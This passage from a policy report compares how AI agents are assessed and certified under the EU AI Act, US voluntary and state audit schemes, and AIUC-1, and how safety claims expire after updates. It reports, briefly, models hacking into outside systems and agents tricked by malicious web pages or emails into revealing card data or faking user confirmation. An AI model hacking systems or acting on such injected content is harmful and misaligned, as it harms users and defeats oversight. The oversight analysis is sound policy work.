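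Jacobs and colleagues' most worrying example is software that a manufacturer makes to order for one patient. Medical device law puts software in its highest risk class if the decisions it informs could cause death. But it exempts most custom-made devices from outside assessment because it relies on other safeguards for them. The AI Act then treats the software as not high-risk, so the vendor avoids both assessment by a notified body and the requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight. Jacobs and colleagues think lawmakers probably didn't intend this.

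A toy manufacturer may assess its own product if it applies harmonised standards. Otherwise, it must go to a notified body. Read literally, Article 6 might therefore make the high-risk status of the AI in a talking teddy bear depend on which standards its manufacturer used. Jacobs and colleagues argue that such products should count as high-risk either way, since Article 43 would otherwise contain a rule that never applies. The amended Article 43 supports their reading, because it lets manufacturers that qualify for self-assessment keep that option only if they also apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

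The article also criticises the procedures for high-risk products. Some product laws let a notified body examine a design without auditing the company. The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment would have added the audit but removed the AI Act's rules on examining the technical documentation. No one would then have had to test or inspect the AI itself if the manufacturer used module H, which relies on quality assurance alone.

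Jacobs and colleagues wrote about that proposal, and the journal accepted their article in March 2026, before Parliament and the Council agreed on the final text. The adopted version fixes most of this problem by requiring an assessment of the quality system and keeping the provisions on documentation, testing and access to the model. It doesn't fix the circular rule, and it adds an exclusion for products that need outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

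The critics work for Germany's national accreditation body, which would have more work if more products needed certifiers, though they state that the views are their own. This interest matters little for their point about custom-made devices, because anyone can check that gap in the text of the two laws. It matters more for their claim that examining an AI system is inconclusive without auditing the company behind it. The PIP case suggests that auditing a company without examining its product is at least as dangerous as the reverse, so requiring both seems right.

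### Machinery leaves the AI Act's main rules

The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so the Act's requirements no longer apply directly to AI that serves as a safety component in a machine. The Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

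The legislators wanted to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules, but they also told the Commission to keep protection consistent with the AI Act. Whether a warehouse robot becomes less safe will depend on how closely the new requirements follow the old ones.

One advantage of machinery law for AI is that it already requires outside assessment of safety functions that rely on machine learning and show "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", as Jacobs and colleagues note. A robot that keeps learning how to avoid people would need this assessment. If its model stays fixed after release, the manufacturer could argue that its behaviour does not evolve, even though the model may be just as unpredictable.

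The Commission's December 2025 proposal on medical devices would move them to Section B alongside machinery. The triage agent would then fall outside the AI Act's main requirements.

### The legal route for each of the six agents

The table applies the amended Act to the example agents, on the assumption that their vendors describe them as this reference does.

| Agent | Classification | Route |
|---|---|---|
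| Meeting scheduler | Not high-risk | No assessment under the AI Act |
| Shopping agent | Not high-risk | No assessment under the AI Act |
| CV-screening agent | High-risk, because it evaluates job applicants | Internal control |
| Medical triage agent | High-risk, as a medical device that needs outside assessment | Notified body, under medical device law |
| Water-utility agent | High-risk, as a safety component in the water supply | Internal control |
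| Coding agent | Not high-risk if the vendor consistently excludes the listed uses | No assessment of the agent, but duties for the model's developer |

The triage agent's route depends on medical device law. Annex III also lists emergency patient triage, which on its own would lead to internal control. But software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs to a device class that requires a notified body, and the amendment confirms that the product law's procedure prevails when both apply. This gives a vendor a reason to call its agent a "health information service". The label shouldn't change the route if the agent still tells patients how urgently they need care, but an authority would have to notice the mislabelling.

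The table also shows that the route depends little on the size of the possible harm. The water-utility agent could poison a town, yet only its vendor has to assess it, while a mood-reading feature in a shopping app may need assessment by a notified body.

### Agents without a fixed purpose

The AI Act's classification relies on vendors knowing what their products are for. This works for the CV-screening agent, but a general-purpose agent can both write software and rank job applicants, so its vendor may not know which it will be used for.

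Under the draft guidelines, if a vendor presents its system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. The coding agent's vendor would then have to show that the agent is suitable for hiring, exam marking and credit scoring, although the vendor never designed it for those uses. If the agent can also analyse faces, the vendor might need a notified body.

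Nearly every vendor will prefer to exclude the listed uses, which requires stating the limits clearly and consistently in all its materials. The guidelines are only a draft, and even the final version won't bind the courts, but an exclusion takes little effort and moves responsibility to the customer. An employer that uses the coding agent to rank applicants anyway can legally become the provider of a high-risk system and have to carry out internal control itself. Under the amended Article 25, the original vendor must normally give such a customer documentation and technical access, but this duty doesn't apply if the vendor clearly ruled out high-risk use.

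The employer would then have to vouch for an agent whose design it can't inspect. That might be fair for a large bank that ignored a clear warning, but a small company whose office manager pasted twenty CVs into a chat window probably won't know that it has taken on a manufacturer's duties.

Blocking a task is therefore more useful than only excluding it from the agent's stated uses. If the vendor makes the agent refuse to rank candidates, and tests how often it does refuse, a customer is less likely to become a provider by accident.

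### What the developer of the model must do

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems built on them. Model developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* describes those companies as entitled to this information.

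Developers of the most capable models have further duties because these models could cause harm on a large scale, which the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

None of this leads to a certificate, and no notified body takes part. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, although the code doesn't create the legal presumption that a harmonised standard does. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to using independent outside evaluators in many cases, unless they search for qualified ones and can't find any.

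The code also requires developers to divide responsibility for risk inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people in these roles need enough money, staff, computing power and information to do the work. This should make it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else is checking, but the company is still mostly supervising itself.

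These duties leave a gap if the coding agent isn't high-risk, because the AI Act then doesn't require anyone to assess the model together with its tools and network access. Those additions create some of the agent's risks, and a start-up may add them months after another company tested the model. Vendors of high-risk agents are in a better position because the amended Act requires them and their model suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance. The amendment also introduced fines for breaking this rule.

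### How the Cyber Resilience Act grades software

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected devices, divides products into classes and requires a stricter assessment for each successive class.

| Class | Examples | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Most apps and other software | The vendor |
| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers, smart-home virtual assistants | The vendor if it fully applies harmonised standards or an accepted equivalent, otherwise a notified body |
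| Important, class II | Firewalls, software that isolates programs from each other | A notified body or a European certification scheme |
| Critical | Smartcards, gateways for smart meters | A European certification scheme if the Commission requires one, otherwise as for class II |

The Cyber Resilience Act's main rules apply from 11 December 2027. Many agents will be ordinary products, which their vendors can assess themselves. A home assistant that controls the locks and heating may fall into class I of the Act's "important" products. A product doesn't move into a higher class just because it contains a component from that class, so a coding agent isn't class II just because it runs its programs in an isolated environment. The Act may not cover an agent that runs purely as an online service.

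Under Class I, a vendor may assess itself if it follows a detailed standard, and otherwise needs an outside assessor. The AI Act applies this rule only to biometrics and some regulated products. Extending it to hiring and water supply would have made self-assessment depend on following a detailed standard, which is what makes it credible. It would also have sent nearly every vendor to a notified body until the delayed standards were ready, which helps explain why legislators didn't do it.

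The two laws overlap on cybersecurity. An agent that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, a rule the 2026 amendment also added to the AI Act. If a high-risk agent is also an important or critical product, the vendor can't use the AI Act's internal control to avoid a stricter cybersecurity assessment.

### The position in December 2026

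Only some of the AI Act's rules apply so far, and the rest will follow by 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The rules on conformity assessment for high-risk agents don't apply yet.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first bans on unacceptable uses of AI |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, rules on notified bodies |
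| August 2026 | Most duties to tell people about AI |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The vendor of the CV-screening agent originally had to comply by August 2026, but the deadline has been extended by 16 months. The triage agent's vendor can't wait until 2028 to find a notified body, because medical device law already applies to the agent.

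The high-risk requirements don't apply to agents already on the market before these dates until their design changes significantly. Agents intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. A vendor could avoid the rules by launching in November 2027, but only while it made no significant design changes, and few agent vendors could keep to that.

Late standards were a main reason for the delay, but in July 2026 the European Union also blamed the slow creation of national authorities and assessment systems. The European standards organisations released a draft standard on quality management systems for public comment in October 2025, but Jacobs and colleagues still described the requested standards as pending in a July 2026 article. A finished standard creates a legal presumption only after the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official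 Journal, so vendors should check there before relying on one.

The Commission's guidelines on classification are late too. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026, but the draft appeared in May. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year.

A notified body must qualify under the AI Act before it can use Annex VII. The amendment created a list of codes that define what each body may assess. The list puts agentic AI under "other emerging AI technologies", separately from generative AI. A notified body also needs a code for a regulated product or for biometrics. There is no code for hiring or water supply, so no notified body can qualify under the Act to assess agents used in those areas, even if a vendor wants it to.

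To confirm that a certifier has been designated, a vendor should check both its name and its codes in NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies. Certifiers' announcements are a poor guide because accreditation or an application is easily mistaken for designation. Notified bodies that already work under the laws for regulated products may temporarily assess the AI in those products too, if they have shown the necessary competence and independence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

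### Why legislators trusted vendors

The AI Act's introduction gives two reasons for relying on internal control and limiting outside assessment "at least in an initial phase": professional certifiers' experience was in product safety, and the risks of AI in hiring or education are of a different kind. When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it also noted that the sector was very innovative and that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to build up. The Commission expected strong enforcement after sale to make up for the lack of outside checks.

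Legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised this design in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They argued that much of the real rule-making would happen in private standards organisations, which have little experience with fundamental rights. They expected outside assessment to be rare, since even vendors of biometric systems could avoid it once standards existed. They also doubted that market surveillance authorities, which were used to checking products, could enforce rules about discrimination, and objected that the draft gave the people affected no way to complain.

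The final Act addresses the last criticism by letting anyone complain to an authority about a suspected breach and letting people ask for an explanation of some decisions that relied on high-risk AI. The other criticisms still largely apply, because biometrics remains the only listed use that can require a notified body, and the standards are private and also late.

But the legislators' argument about expertise was also reasonable. Certificates for medical devices became compulsory before there were enough notified bodies to issue them.

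The reliance on enforcement after sale is harder to defend. For most of the rules on high-risk systems, the maximum fine for a violation is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. The 2026 amendment extended the lower limit to somewhat larger companies. A start-up with €2 million in sales would pay at most €60,000. If it could gain €300,000 by skipping its tests, even the certainty of a fine wouldn't deter it. Authorities can also take an agent off the market, which would hurt a small vendor more than the fine, but they have to find the false declaration first.

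The Commission can require assessment by notified bodies for hiring, water supply and the other listed uses without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Reports of serious incidents will provide some evidence about harm, but a CV-screening agent could reject good applicants without anyone ever reporting it. Certifiers have little reason to hire specialists in hiring or water treatment while the Act gives them no way to qualify for that work.

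## What rules and voluntary schemes outside the EU require

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act. The main federal commitment to outside checks on AI is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" here means AI, because Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use the new term. Three states have passed measures on AI auditors. A private standard called AIUC-1 is the closest thing to a product certificate for agents.

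### The White House accord

The six companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also sell agents, are not among them. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
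2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Large companies already check their accounts in much the same way, with internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee. The wording about hacking follows several incidents in 2026 in which signatories' own models got into other organisations' systems.

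The accord gave no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with Trump's AI task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
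| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for introducing technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum company standards for those safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

Each company writes its own standards but may hire its auditor a month before it has them, which is odd because the auditor will presumably check the company against those standards. The board committee could meet to review compliance on the day the standards take effect. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that the companies "will aim to" hold that meeting.

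### What the accord leaves undefined

The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai warns that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments that differ greatly in rigour. One might pay a consultancy to read its policies for a fortnight, while the other lets a specialist team attack its models for three months.

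The accord also sets no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company that signs a contract on 31 December has met its deadline even if the report takes two years. It doesn't settle whether anyone outside the company will see the results. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and a hospital or bank that uses the company's models may learn only that an audit took place.

Large customers can fill some of these gaps by asking, before they renew a contract, who the auditor is, which models and controls it examined, and when they can read the report. A developer that has paid for a serious audit should be willing to answer these questions.

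### The argument over self-policing

The Trump administration presents the accord as an alternative to regulation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and that his adviser David Sacks credited them with "accepting responsibility" for safety.

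The best argument for this approach is that it is fast. If the companies keep to their dates, each will have an external auditor three months after the signing. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, but its requirements for high-risk uses still don't apply. The companies also know more about their models than any regulator does, and a voluntary agreement is easier to revise than a statute when somebody discovers a new danger.

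A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty under it, so the main deterrent is embarrassment. Government officials can add some pressure because their agencies are large customers. In October, the task force's leaders warned companies that late reporting of incidents and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated". However, they didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the task force's first official meeting that week, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

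There is also reason to doubt that the internal layers will work. Basu recounts that on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team is little use if managers can ignore it. The board committee could help if the team can reach it directly.

Before the signing, a September poll found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The article also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. This makes it harder to trust the government as a neutral judge of whether the signatories keep their word, though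 it doesn't show that the donation bought lenient treatment.

Some signatories regard the accord as incomplete, including Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The accord also says that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. The task force has until about 12 February 2027, 120 days from 15 October, to decide how the government should handle AI. It has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability", among other risks. Trump has also considered a ten-person board to police AI safety.

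### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The state House had passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

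| Question | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|
| Who needs an audit? | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year |
| What does the auditor examine? | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework, whether its internal controls work, and any material gaps |
| How often? | Every year |
| What becomes public? | A summary of the audit |
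| What are the penalties? | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Who enforces the law? | Only the state's attorney general |
| When does it start? | 1 January 2027 for most duties, 1 January 2028 for audits |

Wilson Sonsini describes the computing threshold, which is ten times the one at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the revenue threshold and penalties, and MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists the auditor's tasks. California and New York already required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a broader shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

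The auditor, however, checks each developer against its own framework. The law requires the framework to cover certain subjects, including cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the risks of using a model inside the company, but a developer that promises little on those subjects can pass more easily than one that promises a lot, much as with ISO/IEC 42001. Illinois also requires developers to publish their frameworks, so critics can compare them and point out which companies have promised less.

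The penalties are also small for companies of this size. The fine for a first violation is at most 0.2% of the revenue at which the law begins to apply. If an audit costs $4 million, a developer that skipped it once and paid the maximum fine would save $3 million. Few developers are likely to do this openly, because everyone would notice the missing summary. Hiring an undemanding auditor would be safer, because the attorney general would find that much harder to prove.

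Finding a demanding auditor may be difficult. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the law requires an audit by "a profession that does not exist". The EU had a similar shortage with medical devices. But Illinois needs far fewer audits, because perhaps a dozen companies in the world will exceed both thresholds by 2028. A handful of good teams could do the work if they don't all depend on the same few clients.

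### California and Virginia start with the auditors

California and Virginia have started by addressing the supply of auditors. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, whose staff testified on the California bills, describes both states' measures.

California has two measures that regulate those who audit AI. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will develop standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations", the American term for AI certifiers. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Neither measure requires developers to buy an audit, so that duty would have to come from another law or from a customer.

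The registry should help buyers spot certifiers that are nothing more than a website. Its value beyond that depends on what auditors must show before joining. If a name, an address and a fee are enough to join, registration will be easy to mistake for proof of competence, and auditors will have good reason to advertise it. A broad definition of "audit" could also force a university group or a two-person security firm to register before a dental practice may pay it to test a meeting scheduler.

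Virginia's HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of AI auditors, under either a new or an existing agency, and to recommend legislation. Legislators may consider a bill in early 2027. Until they pass one, no company in Virginia has to commission or publish an audit.

Supporters of these measures often compare them to financial auditing. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the energy company Enron's books, as evidence of how much an auditor's reputation is at stake. But Andersen approved false accounts even though its reputation was worth billions. Congress evidently didn't think reputation was enough, because in 2002 it created a board that inspects audit firms and can bar them from the work. AI auditors have no such inspector yet, though a licensing agency in Virginia could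 become one.

### Federal bills could help the states or overrule them

*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the FRONTIER Act, one of several proposals put before Congress, "a meaningful step forward". Germer objects that it lacks truly independent verification and doesn't make companies keep records as events happen, so oversight would begin too late. The point about records is a good one, because an auditor who arrives in December can't reconstruct why a developer released a model in March if nobody wrote down the reasons at the time.

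The Great American AI Act, which also has a part on independent verification, is still a draft. Vendors cannot plan an assessment around either proposal today.

The White House has also proposed a National Policy Framework for AI, which would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory body. *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as not enacted. The framework can't override state laws unless Congress turns it into a statute.

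The Illinois audits don't start until January 2028, which leaves Congress more than a year to cancel them. A certifier that hires ten specialists now might lose most of their expected work before the first audit. Developers can also put off preparing in the hope that they will never have to.

### AIUC-1, a standard for the agent itself

AIUC-1 is a voluntary certification standard for AI agents that applies regardless of the underlying model or the vendor's revenue. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that also sells insurance for agents. A vendor usually seeks the certificate because a large customer's security department wants evidence before it will approve a purchase.

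The standard has six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society. For the shopping agent, an assessor would look at questions such as these:

- Can a seller's web page trick the agent into revealing card details?
- Does it invent products or prices?
- Does it call the payment tool when it shouldn't?
- Who at the company has to respond when it fails?

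Some of these questions require documents and interviews, and others require attacks on the running agent. An approved outside auditor carries out the assessment. The certificate lasts a year, with new technical tests every quarter.

In October 2026, AIUC and the accountants' body AICPA announced a joint offering that combines AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination of the vendor's security controls. This gives buyers evidence about both the vendor and its agent. For example, the SOC 2 report can show whether the vendor removes former employees' access to customer data, and the AIUC-1 tests can show whether an outsider can trick the agent into revealing that data.

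The AICPA also requires SOC 2 reports to come from licensed accounting firms, which must follow professional rules on independence and let other accountants review their work. These rules don't ensure that an accountant is skilled at testing AI agents by attacking them. Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each lack some of the other's knowledge.

Buyers should ask for the numbers behind an AIUC-1 certificate. Suppose the certifier runs 300 purchases each quarter and finds no unconfirmed charge. The year's 1,200 clean trials would support a failure rate below about 1 in 400, but only if the agent stayed the same all year. If the vendor changed the model every quarter, each version has only 300 trials, which support a bound of about 1 in 100.

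### Can an insurer be a good certifier?

AIUC wrote the standard and also earns money from insuring the agents that meet it. Its supporters consider this a strength, because an insurer that pays for an agent's failures wants to know which agents will fail. Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark is still on appliances, has a similar origin. American fire insurers backed its predecessor in the 1890s because faulty electrical equipment was burning down buildings they had insured.

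Insurance can also lead vendors to adopt a voluntary standard they would otherwise ignore. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude claims related to generative AI from general liability policies. A start-up that loses its cover this way may be unable to sign a contract with a hospital or bank. If an AIUC-1 certificate gets it insured again, it has a commercial reason to fix any problems the tests find.

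An insurer has a stronger incentive to screen agents carefully when it bears the loss itself. Suppose a vendor pays €50,000 for €1 million of cover. Ignoring its other costs, an insurer that keeps the whole risk loses money on average if the chance of a full claim is above 5%, so it should refuse agents that look riskier than that. A company that passes the risk to other insurers for a 15% commission earns €7,500 even if the chance is 20%. It gains from every certificate it can justify, at least until the other insurers notice the claims and stop accepting its business.

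Buyers should therefore ask how much of the risk the company behind a certificate keeps. An insurer can also have a conflict of interest after an accident. If it concludes that the standard missed an obvious danger, it has to choose between warning every customer and protecting the reputation of a product it sells. Using an outside auditor helps, but the auditor still tests against a standard that the insurer controls.

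The comparison with fire is also weaker when harm goes unreported. A burnt building produces a claim within days, so insurers quickly learned which wiring was dangerous. An applicant whom the CV-screening agent unfairly rejects will probably never claim, so the insurer's records will make the agent look safe. Insurance is a much better reason to trust a certificate for the shopping agent, because customers can see its failures on their bank statements.

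### Most other countries rely on self-assessment

The American preference for letting companies assess themselves is common elsewhere. In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules for general-purpose AI in twenty "AI middle powers", which exclude the United States and China. Of the 136 provisions they recorded, 90 (about 66%) involve self-assessment and only 30 (about 22%) allow for an independent party.

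These percentages are a rough guide, because one binding provision can matter more than ten recommendations. They also don't show how often independent assessments take place. A rule that allows outside assessment may lead to none if self-assessment is cheaper and equally acceptable.

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, companies should try to obtain verification or certification before they offer "high-impact" AI, but neither is compulsory. Public bodies that want to use such AI must give priority to certified products. A vendor can therefore sell an uncertified agent to private customers but may lose government contracts. This approach suits a country with few certifiers because it creates some demand for certification without stopping sales while vendors wait to be certified.

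### A developer's audit is not evidence about an agent

The accord and the Illinois law cover companies that train frontier models. Most agent vendors rent their models, so neither applies to them. Under the definitions published by the Illinois General Assembly, a developer deploys a model by making it available to someone else for uses that include "combination with other software". A start-up that combines the model with a payment tool has built an agent, but it hasn't trained a frontier model, so it doesn't need an audit.

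The Illinois framework also concerns a different kind of harm, catastrophic risk. California's earlier law, on which Illinois largely modelled its own, sets the threshold for such risks at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A triage agent that wrongly sends one patient home each week would never reach that threshold. A hospital considering that agent would learn little from most of these schemes, as the table shows.

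| Scheme | What the assessor examines | What the hospital learns about the triage agent |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | A model developer's safety controls | Possibly nothing, since publication is optional |
| Illinois SB 315 | A large developer's compliance with its own framework | Whether the model's supplier manages catastrophic risks as promised |
| California registry | The registry lists auditors and assesses no agents | Whether an auditor has registered |
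| AIUC-1 with SOC 2 | The agent and its vendor | How the tested version behaved, and whether the vendor's security controls work |

A developer's audit still has some value to the hospital. If it shows that the developer keeps attackers away from the model and investigates incidents, the triage vendor has a sounder component to build on. But the audit can't show how often the finished agent mistakes a heart attack for indigestion.

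The OCC (2026), the US federal agency that supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI and agents in activities such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. The framework covers the permitted use of each system, its risk tier, human control, vendors, testing and monitoring. An examiner can therefore ask what a particular agent does inside a bank, including what happens if its vendor fails. Examiners don't issue a certificate that other banks could use, but a bank has a strong reason to demand the vendor's test records before an examiner asks for them.

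New York City's law on hiring tools also applies to the deployed product. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, which gives employers room to decide that theirs isn't covered. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

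## Keeping a safety claim valid after release

New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit that is up to a year old. Within a year, the vendor of an AI agent may replace the underlying model, add tools and rewrite the agent's instructions, while attackers learn how to trick it. The audit may then be a poor guide to the version in use, although it still accurately describes the version the auditor tested.

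### A year of updates to the shopping agent

The shopping agent's claim about unconfirmed charges covers version 4.2 and expires early if the model, tools or permissions change. The table shows a year of invented changes to the agent. In this example, the vendor retests the agent and renews the claim each time it lapses.

| Date | What changes | Does the current claim still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | The vendor translates the settings menu into Polish | Yes, if the confirmation screen stays the same |
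| January 2027 | The vendor rewrites the agent's instructions so that it asks fewer questions | On paper, but nobody knows whether it is still true |
| February | The supplier withdraws the model and the vendor switches to a newer one | No |
| March | Fraudsters design a page that makes the agent think its user has confirmed | The test result stands, but it no longer describes the risk |
| April | The vendor releases an urgent fix | Not until the vendor has tested the fix |
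| May | The agent gets a tool that searches the user's email for discount codes | No, and attackers can now reach it by email |
| September | The agent gets permission to raise its own spending limit | No, and the vendor needs a different claim |

A vendor's declaration and a certificate both describe one version of an agent, so a later change can invalidate either. But with a declaration, the vendor alone decides whether a change matters. A certifier can disagree with the vendor, though only if it hears about the change.

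The January update shows a gap in the claim's wording. The vendor listed changes to the model, tools and permissions as reasons for early expiry but left out changes to the agent's instructions, which can affect how often the agent asks for confirmation just as much. If the vendor edits the instructions on its own server and keeps the same version number, neither customers nor the certifier will notice.

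An agent can also change without any update. If it remembers that its user has approved the last thirty coffee orders, it may stop asking for approval before it orders coffee. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) call this behavioural drift in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, and conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace can't currently meet the AI Act's requirements.

### When EU law requires a new assessment

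The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change after release that the vendor did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the agent's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples.

The rule covers only high-risk agents, so it will apply to the CV-screening agent but not to the shopping agent. Letting the agent reject applicants without a recruiter is clearly a substantial modification if the vendor had presented the agent as a tool for advising recruiters, while a faster results page clearly isn't. A new model is harder to classify because the vendor can't know whether it affects compliance without testing the agent, and that testing is much of the work of a new assessment.

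Planning the change in advance can avoid this problem. Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after release are not substantial modifications if the vendor determined them beforehand and assessed them at the start. It is less clear whether a planned replacement of the whole model is also exempt. The definition of a substantial modification in effect excludes any change the vendor foresaw or planned, but the explicit exception mentions only systems that continue to learn, and an agent doesn't learn when its vendor installs a different model. The Commission has announced guidelines on substantial modification, which may settle the question. Until then, a cautious vendor should plan for a new model but still expect to repeat the assessment.

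The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts such plans for medical devices that use AI. It expects each plan to describe the changes, give a method for testing them and assess their risks. The CV-screening agent's vendor could write a similar plan with its own numbers.

| Part of the plan | What the vendor could write |
|---|---|
| Changes covered | A newer model from the same supplier, or clearer instructions with the same ranking criteria |
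| Changes not covered | New sources of data about applicants, or rejection without a recruiter |
| Test | The old and new versions rank the same 5,000 past applications, which the developers have never seen |
| Limits | The new version overlooks at most 5% of qualified applicants, and at most 7% in any age group |
| Release | 5% of customers get the new version for the first two weeks |
| If it fails | The vendor restores the old version within an hour |
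| Notice | Customers receive the test results before the change |

The vendor can restore the old version only if the model's supplier keeps the old model available, so the vendor needs that promise in its contract with the supplier. The plan's limits on what can change matter most. A plan that allows "improvements to any component" would let the vendor avoid reassessment forever, and under internal control the vendor approves its own plan.

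### Four ways to keep checking

A vendor or certifier can reassess every version, retest at fixed intervals, audit how the vendor makes changes, or monitor the agent continuously. The costs below are illustrative and assume that the shopping agent gets a new version every month.

| Option | Yearly cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess every version | €2.4 million, at €200,000 each | New attacks and drift between versions |
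| Retest every quarter | €200,000, at €50,000 each | Faults that appear between tests |
| Audit the change process | €40,000 | A careful process can still approve a bad version |
| Monitor continuously | €150,000 for staff and storage | Failures that leave no trace in the logs |

Full reassessment of every version would cost more than many start-ups earn, and it would encourage vendors to save up fixes for one large release. Quarterly retests, which AIUC-1 uses, are much cheaper but can leave a fault in place for months. If an update made the day after a test causes unconfirmed charges in 1% of 10,000 daily purchases, customers could face about 9,000 such charges before the next test.

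Auditing the change process is cheapest because the auditor reads records instead of running the agent. The auditor would find that nobody tested January's new instructions. But this kind of audit has the same weakness as the audits of PIP's quality system.

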